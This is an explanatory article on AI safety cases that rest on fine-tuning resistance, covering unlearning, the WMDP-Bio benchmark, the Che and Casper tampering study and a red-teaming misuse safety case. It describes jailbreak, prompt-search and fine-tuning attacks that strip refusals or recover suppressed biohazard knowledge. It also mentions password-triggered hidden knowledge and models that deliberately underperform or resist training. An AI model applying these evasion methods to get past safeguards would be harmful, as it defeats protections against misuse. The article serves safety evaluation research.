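# Safety cases based on resistance to fine-tuning: the claim for closed-weight models and the weaker claim for open-weight models

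## Two safety claims and the fine-tuning test behind them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use and setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft, and since 2024 researchers and developers have tried to write them for large language models. Some of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A developer who worries that a model could help someone make a biological weapon can fine-tune it briefly on dangerous material and measure how much dangerous ability appears.

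A good result proves different things depending on who can access the model's parameters (or weights), the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the parameters private, and others use the model through a service such as a website. Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model can try to establish an absolute claim, that the model's risk is below a stated level. Developers of open-weight models have tended to settle for the comparative claim that releasing the model adds little or nothing to the risk from what is already available.

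### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted them in 1965. Carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building safety followed. The paper quotes a definition of a safety case as an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case therefore has a claim about a system in a given setting, evidence such as test results, and an argument that connects the two. Test results alone are not enough, because someone still has to explain why a laboratory score is relevant outside the laboratory. If the setting changes, the argument may fail even though the evidence is as good as before.

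Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, applied the method to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. They say a developer must show that the probability of catastrophe during a fixed deployment period is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. They group the possible arguments into four types: the system cannot do the harm (inability), it cannot do the harm given the restrictions around it (control), it could do the harm but reliably does not (trustworthiness), or credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference).

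Fine-tuning is part of the inability argument, which claims that a model lacks the ability to help someone cause a particular harm. Experts list the ways someone could cause the harm with the model's help, then design harmless proxy tasks that a model must be able to do before it could help in any of those ways. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after being fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning is included because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt, or that an advanced model deliberately underperformed. Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as models improve, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

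*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a later paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes a proposal for models that do have the ability. The developer measures how much its safeguards slow attackers down and uses the result to argue that misuse risk stays below a level it chose in advance.

Some safety engineers think AI developers have borrowed the idea of a safety case badly. Feakins and colleagues object that developers test a finished model, find no problem and call the result a safety case, whereas aircraft are safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout development, rather than because of successful test flights. The objection applies to most fine-tuning tests, which come at the end of development. It is weaker against a developer who chose the training data with the danger in mind and uses fine-tuning to check whether that choice worked.

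### What fine-tuning does to a model

A language model writes by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) over and over. During training, a program feeds it a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is larger the worse the predictions were. The program then works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. One such update is a gradient step:

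$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

θ is the parameters, L is the loss on the batch, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Training software uses refined versions of this rule, but the idea is the same.

In a few-shot fine-tuning attack, the attacker fine-tunes a model on a small number of examples, about a hundred or fewer, to bring out behaviour that someone had suppressed. In one such attack in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the attacker goes through 64 examples twice, in batches of eight. Each pass takes eight gradient steps, so the whole attack takes 16.

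Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every number in the model, which for a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. A model consists largely of big tables of numbers (matrices) that multiply the signals passing through. If θ₀ is one of these, with k rows and d columns, then in the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, the layer's output for an input x becomes

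$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x$$

where θ_A has r rows and d columns, θ_B has k rows and r columns, and the rank r is much smaller than k or d. Only θ_A and θ_B change during training. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, that means 131,072 trainable numbers in place of about 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion, and a third of the memory. Afterwards the attacker can add the product θ_Bθ_A into θ₀ and has an ordinary model that runs as fast as the original. Low-rank fine-tuning therefore puts large models within reach of people who could not afford to retrain them in full.

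### What WMDP-Bio measures

After the training, researchers test the model. They can't responsibly do this by having it help build a weapon, so they use substitutes, and the most common in this field is WMDP-Bio. It is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. One version of the paper lists 1,520 biology questions out of 4,157, but the counts differ between versions.

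The questions deliberately avoid the most dangerous knowledge. They cover its precursors, its components and closely related knowledge, on topics such as virology and the history of bioweapons. The developers removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive, including 122 biology questions too hazardous to publish, which they used as a check. Two models, tested before and after training meant to remove the knowledge, scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones. Scores on the public questions therefore seem to track the more dangerous knowledge, at least for those two models.

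WMDP scores are an uncertain measure of danger. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. Helping with a weapon might also require reading images or using software tools, which multiple-choice questions do not test. Che and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between scores on WMDP-Bio and a separate biology test from the AI Security Institute, which leaves more than half of the variation in one test unexplained by the other.

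The multiple-choice format can also inflate scores. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model that rises from 25% to 46% under fine-tuning may have learned a test-taking trick and no biology. The paper drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868, and adds a second version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

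### Refusal, suppression and ignorance

A model can fail to give harmful help for three quite different reasons.

- **It refuses.** Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests that it may still be able to fulfil. The knowledge is intact.
- **Its developer suppressed the knowledge.** Unlearning is training meant to remove a particular body of knowledge from a finished model. Li and colleagues did this by pushing the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a novice, while holding its activity on ordinary text in place.
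- **It never learned the material.** Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before training begins.

Evaluators often cannot tell these apart by prompting the model. After Li and colleagues applied unlearning to a model with 34 billion parameters, its score on WMDP-Bio fell from 76.3% to 30.9%. For one biology question and one computer security question, they then ran an automated search for a string of text that would make the model answer. The search succeeded within 50 rounds on the original model, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's internal activity did only slightly better than chance at recovering the answers. The knowledge appeared to be gone, but Li and colleagues concede that their method does not stop someone who has the weights from training it back in.

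Enough training will teach a model almost anything, so regaining knowledge through fine-tuning shows that the model had it all along only if little training was needed. The small attack described above uses 64 passages of at most 512 tokens each, or fewer than 33,000 tokens in total. That is about as much text as a handful of research papers, too little to teach a model virology. If the score still jumps by tens of points on questions the passages do not answer, the training must have uncovered something the model already held. The inference is stronger when the passages have nothing to do with biology, which is why Che and colleagues included runs on Wikipedia text.

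One explanation, from Jain and colleagues (quoted by O'Brien and colleagues), is that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without changing them, so a little more fine-tuning removes the wrapper. A model that was never trained on the material has no hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to supply the facts.

Brief fine-tuning is a harder test of whether a model lacks an ability than any list of prompts, but it is not conclusive. Clymer and colleagues list ways it can miss an ability. The model may be able to do the task in a way the examples do not show. The examples may be too few or too alike, or the optimisation may go wrong, for instance because of a badly chosen learning rate. They also say that a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training on purpose. In 2024 they judged that researchers did not yet understand well when the method works.

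### Four kinds of access

How much of this matters depends on what an attacker can access. Tampering means any change to a model's parameters or internal activations, including fine-tuning, whereas a prompt attack changes only the model's input.

| Access | What an attacker can change | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The input | Filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, close accounts, withdraw the model |
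| Fine-tuning service | The input and the training examples; the developer's own computers do the training | All of the above, and also screen the examples and test the resulting model |
| Stolen weights | Everything | Guard against theft beforehand; nothing once a thief has the copy |
| Downloaded weights | Everything | Choose what to release; nothing to copies already out |

Someone who steals a model's weights can technically do the same things with them as someone who downloads them. But more people can download weights, because that takes only an internet connection, while stealing them takes the skill to break into a company. If someone finds a new way to draw out a dangerous ability a year after release, the developer of a closed-weight model can patch or withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall or change the copies people have already downloaded.

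### The two claims, premise by premise

For a closed-weight model that outsiders reach only through prompts, the absolute claim needs all of the following.

1. **Proxy.** A model that scores below a chosen mark on the test cannot help attackers enough to push the risk above the stated level.
2. **Result.** After fine-tuning with a stated number of examples and steps, the model still scores below that mark.
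3. **Bound.** Fine-tuning of that size brings out at least as much dangerous ability as any prompt attack that attackers will find and can afford.
4. **Access.** Attackers have prompts and nothing more. Nobody steals the weights, and no service lets customers fine-tune around the test.
5. **Duration.** Premises 1 to 4 stay true for as long as the model is in use, including when the developer connects it to new tools or sources of information.
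6. **Conclusion.** The risk from this model, in this setting, lies below the stated level.

The fine-tuning test establishes only the result in premise 2. The bound in premise 3 is empirical, and the evidence for it comes mainly from one set of experiments on small models. The argument also requires less than a full inability argument in Clymer and colleagues' sense, which must hold even if the model's weights are public. If a model stayed harmless under any amount of fine-tuning an attacker could pay for, the developer could drop the access premise and make the absolute claim for an open-weight model too.

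No developer has shown that for a capable model, and so the argument for an open release usually takes another form.

1. **Baseline.** Attackers can already obtain and use a known set of models and tools, and will go on being able to.
2. **Result.** On tests of dangerous ability the new model does no better than this baseline, or only slightly better.
3. **Equal effort.** The testers tried as hard to draw the ability out of the new model as out of the old ones, with fine-tuning as well as prompts.
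4. **Relevance.** The tests pick up the differences that matter to an attacker, cost and ease of use among them.
5. **Substitution.** People who would misuse the new model could do about the same harm with the baseline.
6. **Duration.** The comparison still holds after outsiders have spent months improving the released weights.
7. **Conclusion.** Releasing the model adds little or nothing to the existing risk.

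This conclusion does not establish how large the existing risk is. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, gives a Meta coding model's results on a 200-question test of troubleshooting in molecular biology. The model scored level with or below open models of similar capability, as a comparative claim requires, but it also scored about as well as the median human expert. Only someone defending an absolute claim would have to address that second result and explain why it is acceptable.

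Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the comparative claim for the company's first open-weight model. The company judges the model's contribution to bioweapons risk immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline, but cautions that WMDP scores do not show operational capability. Although this limitation usually makes a high score less worrying, it also makes a comparison based on scores less reassuring. A 34-billion-parameter model already scored 76.3% on WMDP-Bio in 2024, so two much stronger models could both score near the top of the scale and still differ widely in how much they would help someone in a laboratory.

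## The 2025 tampering study: fine-tuning as a stress test for closed models

The absolute claim for a closed-weight model depends on its bound premise, that a small amount of fine-tuning brings out at least as much dangerous ability as any prompt attackers will find. Most of the evidence for this premise comes from a study that Che and colleagues released in February 2025 and published in a machine learning journal later that year.

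The study is based on an old idea from engineering. Before anyone rides in a lift designed for ten people, engineers test it with a much heavier load, because cables wear and passengers miscount. A lift that holds the heavier load has a margin for problems the test did not anticipate. Users of a closed-weight model can only send it prompts, but the developer can also change its parameters, and so can attack the model more harshly than any user can.

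The analogy with load testing is imperfect because fine-tuning and prompting are different kinds of stress. A cable that holds two tonnes will hold one, but only experiments can establish whether fine-tuning is a harder test for a model than prompting.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, and used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints (snapshots) during each method's training, which makes 64 models. They report a total of 65, apparently because they also count the unmodified original.

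Gradient difference trains the model to predict hazardous text badly and ordinary text well. Representation rerouting changes the model so that its internal activations on dangerous topics point in directions unrelated to the usual ones. TAR (tamper attack resistance) trains the model against a simulated fine-tuning attacker.

The researchers then attacked every model in eleven ways and measured how far its WMDP-Bio score rose. The table shows how many forward passes (running the model on some input) and backward passes (computing the gradient) each attack used.

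| Attack | What the tester does | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompt attacks* | | | |
| GCG | Swaps tokens in a string, using gradients as a guide | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | Searches for a string in a similar way | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| BEAST | Builds a string piece by piece without gradients | 630 | 0 |
| PAIR, adapted | Has another language model write and revise a string | 1,920 | 0 |
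| Human prompt | Writes a preface presenting the test as a verified answer key | 0 | 0 |
| *Tampering attacks* | | | |
| Embedding attack | Alters the numbers that represent the input tokens | 600 | 600 |
| Latent attack | Alters the model's activity at an internal layer | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | Deletes the 15% of weights that seem to matter least | 224 | 0 |
| Benign fine-tuning | Trains a low-rank addition on Wikipedia text | 1–16 | 1–16 |
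| Low-rank fine-tuning | Trains a low-rank addition on biology text | 1–16 | 1–16 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all parameters on biology text | 1–16 | 1–16 |

Fine-tuning takes little compute by this measure. The passes handle different amounts of text, so their counts are only roughly comparable, but a developer with enough compute for an automated prompt search also has enough for 16 gradient steps.

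The comparison with prompt attacks somewhat favours fine-tuning. Each prompt attack had to use a single string for many different questions, whereas a real attacker can tailor a prompt to one request. PAIR normally generates a new prompt each time, but Che and colleagues changed it to produce a reusable ending. They also left out two other prompt attacks, translation and very long inputs full of examples, because neither worked in their setting.

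According to the main text, every fine-tuning run stayed within 16 steps and 128 examples, but the appendix lists some runs with 400 examples and 25 or 50 steps. A developer who wants to cite the study in a safety case needs to know the fine-tuning budget behind each result, since the case depends on a stated number of examples and steps.

### How far the scores rose

No unlearning method withstood every attack. Even with each method's best checkpoint, at least one attack raised the score by 8 percentage points or more. Fine-tuning could raise the score by more than 30 points for every method that left the model generally useful.

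One of the smallest and most informative attacks was a single gradient step on 64 passages of harmless biology, drawn from a collection that the unlearning methods were supposed to leave alone. It raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One update on harmless text cannot teach a model much about dangerous pathogens, so the knowledge must already have been in the model.

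Che and colleagues' central result is that the bound held for 64 of the 65 models. On each of these, the better of two fine-tuning attacks, one low-rank and one full, did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks.

They then repeated the comparison with a proprietary prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which only the authors affiliated with the institute knew about. This time fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of 65 models, but the prompt attack got more out of the other five. This second result matters more for a safety case, because a developer has to worry about attacks that other people will invent later.

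In the paper's results, fine-tuning attacks over-estimate vulnerability to prompts, which is why a cautious evaluator would want to use them. One sentence of the paper describes them as over-estimating robustness, which contradicts these results.

A tampering attack can be useful even if it doesn't set an upper bound. Pruning, benign fine-tuning, and the embedding and latent attacks tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks, so they help an evaluator predict which models are weak. However, only the success of pruning and benign fine-tuning correlated clearly with the success of the institute's attack.

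To see how much the attacks had in common, the researchers ran a principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. The table had a row for each model and a column for each attack, and the researchers gave more weight to models on which unlearning had worked well. Three components explained 89% of the variation. They would have explained much less if the eleven attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses, so there is some reason to expect that a model's response to known attacks carries over to unknown ones. But part of the pattern comes from the choice of attacks and models. Success rates for the prompt attacks correlate with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, and many of the models are snapshots from the same training run.

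Che and colleagues also tried to predict how each model would fare under its worst prompt attack from its results under other attacks. With four predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from r = 0.77 to 0.83. It did not consistently improve predictions for the *average* prompt attack. The researchers suspect that the experiment understates the value of tampering, because results under one prompt attack in this set reveal a good deal about results under the others, and a truly new attack might differ more. That is fair, although such an attack might also differ more from the tampering attacks.

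Tampering results on WMDP-Bio did not predict well how the models performed on the institute's own biology evaluation. A developer worried about several dangerous abilities would therefore have to fine-tune and test for each one.

### Models that refuse

The study also covers refusal training, applying the same kinds of attack to nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Most had extra safety training, and one had been trained to comply with everything. Here the researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

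Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models. The other model already complied with everything, so there were no refusals to remove. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but this is less impressive given that nine models can produce at most eight components. With so few models, the researchers found no reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks.

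Che and colleagues also tried Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that runs over several turns of conversation. Models that were weak against tampering tended to be weak against Cascade, but fine-tuning did not generally do better than Cascade. They attribute this to the extra turns, since they gave the tampered models only single requests. Whatever the reason, the result is a counterexample to the bound premise, because a prompt attack that already existed in early 2025 could match or beat the fine-tuning test. An evaluator could try to repair the test by also questioning the fine-tuned model over several turns, but the evidence for that version would have to come from new experiments.

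In practice, a refusal-trained model is unlikely to resist tampering well enough for this to matter. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, trying 40 settings for each attack on each model. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied with harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. In smaller trials, a model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93, so the weakness is not limited to small models. These experiments compare tampering attacks with one another, not with prompts, so they are not evidence for or against the bound.

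Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that rule, their search for the most harmful settings produced a version of Qwen3-8B that looked very dangerous, but its general score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model might agree to any request but give little useful help. This is less of a problem with WMDP-Bio, because a badly damaged model cannot answer hard biology questions correctly.

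### Two safety cases for the same model

Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring below 0.35 on WMDP-Bio knows too little to help with a biological weapon. The mark is purely illustrative. These are the results that Che and colleagues report for two of their methods, as fractions of questions answered correctly:

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
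| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The rerouted model would pass a safety case based on prompts. Five attacks, some with thousands of attempts, raised its score by only two points, to 0.28, which is still seven points below the threshold. The same model would fail a case based on tampering, where its score of 0.66 is 31 points above the threshold. A developer relying on prompts would take the 0.28 as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge, while one relying on tampering would take the 0.66 as a sign that the model has all of it and nobody has yet found the prompt that elicits it.

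TAR also passes when tested with prompts. Under tampering it misses the threshold by one point, which is about the sampling error on a test of well over a thousand questions. But the TAR model can barely write fluent text, so nobody would want to deploy it. Hossain and colleagues found similar damage in a version of TAR built for refusal, which scored about 0.18 on their general test, compared with 0.45 for the original model.

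None of the eight methods passes the stricter test, since fine-tuning raised the score of every useful one by more than 30 points from a starting score close to guessing. A developer who adopts this test must find a better way to remove the knowledge, argue from monitoring and other restrictions instead, or withhold the model. If no prompt ever gets the rerouted model above 0.28, a developer who withholds it has given up a useful product for no benefit.

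One case suggests that the caution is worth it. RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP, withstood many automated prompt attacks, but some of the same researchers later got hazardous information out of an RMU model with hand-written conversations, as Deeb and Roger (2024) recount in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Fine-tuning would have correctly warned that RMU was less robust than the automated attacks suggested.

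### Recovering knowledge and teaching it

Whether fine-tuning uncovered existing knowledge or taught new facts matters a good deal for a closed-weight model. A clever prompt may also draw out knowledge the model already had. But if the facts came from the training passages, someone limited to prompts would have to supply them, and the developer may be rejecting a model that lacks the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to separate the two. Their standard for removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the unlearning has worked, then the model's parameters should look the same, apart from chance, as they would have looked if the answer had been 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the trained parameters and U(θ) the parameters after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

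$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers approximate it. They collect independent facts, meaning that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they split the facts into two sets, T and V, fine-tune the model on T, and test it on V. Fine-tuning on T cannot have taught the model the facts in V, because those facts are not in T and do not follow from it. If the model can now answer questions about V, the information was still in its weights and unlearning had only hidden it.

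This design keeps the training and test facts separate, so it permits much heavier training than a few-shot attack without invalidating the results. The main experiments trained on 628 facts and tested on 157, with up to six passes through the training facts at a range of learning rates.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three sets of facts that the model had picked up in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from a general knowledge test, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. They measured the result as

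$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V, unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V, original model after retraining on T}}$$

When unlearning did little harm to the model's other knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88%. If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores about 62% after retraining. A model guessing at random would score 25%, a recovery rate of 36%. Even when unlearning was strong enough to ruin the model's other abilities, retraining often brought the hidden facts back.

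In the one exception, Deeb and Roger invented a set of people with random birth years, fine-tuned the model on them, and then tried to make it unlearn them. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning is shallowly embedded and easy to erase. If so, researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just taught the model will overestimate how well it works, because the dangerous knowledge in a real model comes from its original training.

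In a control test, a model with no earlier training on the birthdays scored no higher than 31.2% after fine-tuning on T, so learning some of the birthdays helped little with the others.

The test's designers acknowledge its limits. A model might hide each fact in a different place, so that uncovering T would not help uncover V. They tried to build a hard case by training birthdays into one half of the model's layers and then using the other half to suppress some of them while keeping others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. That is encouraging, but an artificial example may not resemble what happens in practice. The test also works only for separate facts. A skill such as programming is hard to divide into independent pieces, and much of what a weapon-maker would want from a model is more like a skill than a collection of separate facts.

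Che and colleagues did not separate their facts in this way, and some of their training passages contain hazardous biology. Part of the rise to 0.66 could therefore come from fine-tuning teaching the model new facts, but their results with harmless passages make it unlikely that this explains much of the rise.

### Does resisting fine-tuning mean resisting prompts?

The bound premise can be written as an inequality. Let s be the score on a test of dangerous ability, M the model, F the set of fine-tuning attacks the developer tries, and P the set of prompts that attackers will find:

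$$\max_{f \in F} s(f(M)) \;\geq\; \max_{p \in P} s(M, p)$$

In the main experiment, F had two members and P had five. In a safety case, P includes every attack anyone thinks of while the model is in use. The study found that the inequality usually held for small sets of attacks, but no theorem extends it to large ones.

A change to the parameters can imitate anything a prompt can do. Someone who knows a successful prompt can collect the answers it produces and train the model to give them without the prompt. But a tester who has only 64 passages of biology doesn't know such a prompt, and a few gradient steps on those passages are not guaranteed to find the right change.

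The inequality fails for the original Llama model, which scored 0.75 under the best prompt attack and 0.71 under the best tampering attack. If it is the 65th model, it is also the single exception in the 64-of-65 result. This failure is harmless because the model had no suppression to undo and both scores are far too high to meet any sensible pass mark.

The count of 65 also overstates the evidence. Eight snapshots of one training run are much alike, so fine-tuning beating prompts on all eight is closer to one confirmation than to eight. All the models derive from a single small model, and Che and colleagues warn that others may behave differently. Even counting every model separately, five misses in 65 is a rate of nearly 8%. A miss is not a catastrophe, but a developer would still need some reason to think the misses are small. Setting the pass mark well below the level that seems dangerous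 would help.

A more serious difficulty is that developers would make this kind of safety case only for a model that resists fine-tuning, and nearly all the useful models in the study did not resist it. Results from those models show that when fine-tuning works, it usually works better than prompting. The developer needs to know whether prompting also fails when fine-tuning fails. The only method in the study that provides evidence on this is TAR, and its models were barely usable.

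Fabien Roger has described how the inference could go wrong in such a case. Suppose a training method makes a model very hard to fine-tune. The model might behave as if it had forgotten the hazardous material unless the prompt contains a secret password. People without the password could fail to extract the knowledge even if they had the parameters. The test that Roger and Deeb devised would then wrongly indicate that the knowledge was gone.

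Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who co-wrote the tampering study, is more optimistic about hidden triggers. In his ten-minute talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (2025), he argued that if a model has a harmful ability, even one behind an unknown trigger, fine-tuning has proved at least as good as any other way of bringing it out. This is compatible with Roger's position, because Casper is generalising from models that researchers have been able to fine-tune, while Roger is asking what happens if one day they can't.

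Roger does not expect that day to come soon. He thinks making a model robust to fine-tuning is hopeless against an attacker with full access and decent resources. If he is right, a developer who tests thoroughly will find that the model fails and will not rely on the bound, but one who tests lightly might wrongly rely on it. RepNoise, one of the eight methods in the tampering study, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger recovered the hidden knowledge from a RepNoise model after trying an extensive list of learning rates, and someone who tried only one or two might have declared the model safe.

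The objection also suggests a check that a developer could run before relying on a new suppression method. The developer would use the method to build a model with a deliberate password, then give the model to testers who do not know the password. If the testers cannot recover the suppressed knowledge by fine-tuning, but the password still unlocks it, then passing the fine-tuning test is weak evidence about any model the method produces.

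### What the researchers claim for safety cases

Che and colleagues write that their findings have direct implications for safety cases because tampering can reveal possible failures that prompts miss. But they add that it is not yet clear how to turn evaluation results into recommendations, and that prompt attacks and tampering may work through different mechanisms. They do not propose a pass mark, an acceptable level of risk, or assumptions about theft, customer fine-tuning and the length of deployment, all of which a complete safety case needs.

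Casper went further in his talk, saying that robustness to few-shot fine-tuning "can be the basis of a safety case for closed-weight models". He thought few-shot fine-tuning attacks could support only the weaker case that an open-weight model is "probably not worse than pre-existing alternatives".

He did not explain the difference, but it follows from what each attacker can do. Fine-tuning a closed-weight model on a few dozen examples is a stronger attack than anything a user who can only prompt it could attempt. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can fine-tune it on thousands of examples, and Casper put the best resistance available at the time at "something like dozens". A few-shot test of an open-weight model therefore applies much less fine-tuning than the model will face.

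Evaluators can still use the same test to compare open-weight models. If a new model shows no more dangerous ability than older ones after the same small fine-tuning attack, it is no worse than they are against attacks of that size. Larger attacks could change the ranking, for instance if the new model learns faster from the same examples. Casper did not say which existing models to compare against, or how much fine-tuning an evaluator should try before calling the new one no worse.

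## The example misuse safety case: turning attacker effort into risk

A model whose dangerous knowledge returns after 500 gradient steps is presumably safer than one whose knowledge returns after 50, but the step counts don't show how much safer. To estimate the risk, a developer also has to estimate how many people would make the effort and what harm they could then do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out this calculation for a hypothetical developer. It is the full version of the AI Security Institute's proposal to measure how much safeguards slow attackers down.

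In the example, tests of the AI assistant without its safeguards have shown that it would help people cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore can't argue that the assistant is incapable of this, and has to rely on the safeguards. A developer whose model fails the fine-tuning test is in much the same position.

### The claim and the people it covers

The developer wants to show that, with safeguards in place, the harm to expect from the assistant stays below a threshold T. The unit could be deaths per year or financial losses. Clymer and colleagues rest this on three further claims:

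1. The assistant can push the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route to harm, such as writing a computer virus.
2. As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows certain policies, the risk from that route stays below T.
3. The safeguards do stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use.

A novice here is someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The calculation excludes expert teams and governments, so the developer needs separate reasons to think the assistant would not help them much.

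The third claim is the one an open-weight developer cannot make. Part of the evidence for it is that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, but many people are both once anyone can download the weights.

The safeguards are typical of a large AI company. The developer trains the assistant to refuse, runs classifiers (separate models that detect harmful text) on its inputs and outputs, checks customers' identities and bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards, and retrains the assistant and classifiers on the reported jailbreaks every 24 hours.

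### What the red team measures

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route. The developer then pays a red team to get past its safeguards and obtain useful answers to as many of these requests as possible. Its members may reword a request, split it into parts or buy a jailbreak on a black market. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give. The results give a curve for each red-teamer, showing requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards.

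Most of the design choices make the red team stronger than a real novice. The developer hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than the others. The contractors are not allowed to own shares in the company, because a shareholder might want the launch to go ahead. Red-teamers can also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs the answers in a useful order.

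Red-teamers keep their accounts even when the safeguards would have banned them, because repeated bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. Instead, for each ban that would have happened, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account. A second red team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that testers can't use.

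A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, could get through the entire set of requests before the next daily update. In the test, the developer therefore also retrains after every three fulfilled requests, the most that experts think a novice could use in a day.

All of this measures attacker effort. A curve might show that a skilled person needed 40 hours to get ten answers, but not how many would-be attackers would spend 40 hours, or how much closer ten answers would bring them to causing harm. The safety case has to get those two figures from other sources.

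### From effort to expected harm

The uplift model combines the red team's results with other estimates. Experts on the threat supply most of these:

- *a*, the number of attempts to expect in a year
- *D*, the damage to expect from a successful attempt
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of how much time attackers are willing to spend
- *p*(*t*), the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, with separate versions for no assistant (*p*<sub>none</sub>), an unprotected assistant (*p*<sub>pre</sub>) and a protected one (*p*<sub>post</sub>)
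- *Q*, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day with the unprotected assistant

The red team supplies *E*(*r*), the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. The risk in any of the three situations is

$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

and the uplift is the difference the protected assistant makes:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

The paper's formula for *R*<sub>none</sub> contains *p*<sub>pre</sub> where it should contain *p*<sub>none</sub>, by the paper's definitions. This looks like a misprint. Anyone who copied the formula into a real safety case would compare the protected assistant with the unprotected one, so the uplift could never be above zero.

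Another equation links the red team's measurement to the chance of success:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice makes two requests a day and needs 40 answered. With an unprotected assistant, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards for all 40 requests takes another 70 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 90. The safeguards reduce risk because fewer people will persist for 90 days than for 20.

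If the safeguards are very good, *p*<sub>post</sub> can drop below *p*<sub>none</sub>, which makes the uplift negative. This can happen because the equation assumes that attackers keep using the assistant however long the evasion takes, whereas real attackers would give up on it and work without it. A cautious developer should treat a negative uplift as zero rather than as a benefit of the release.

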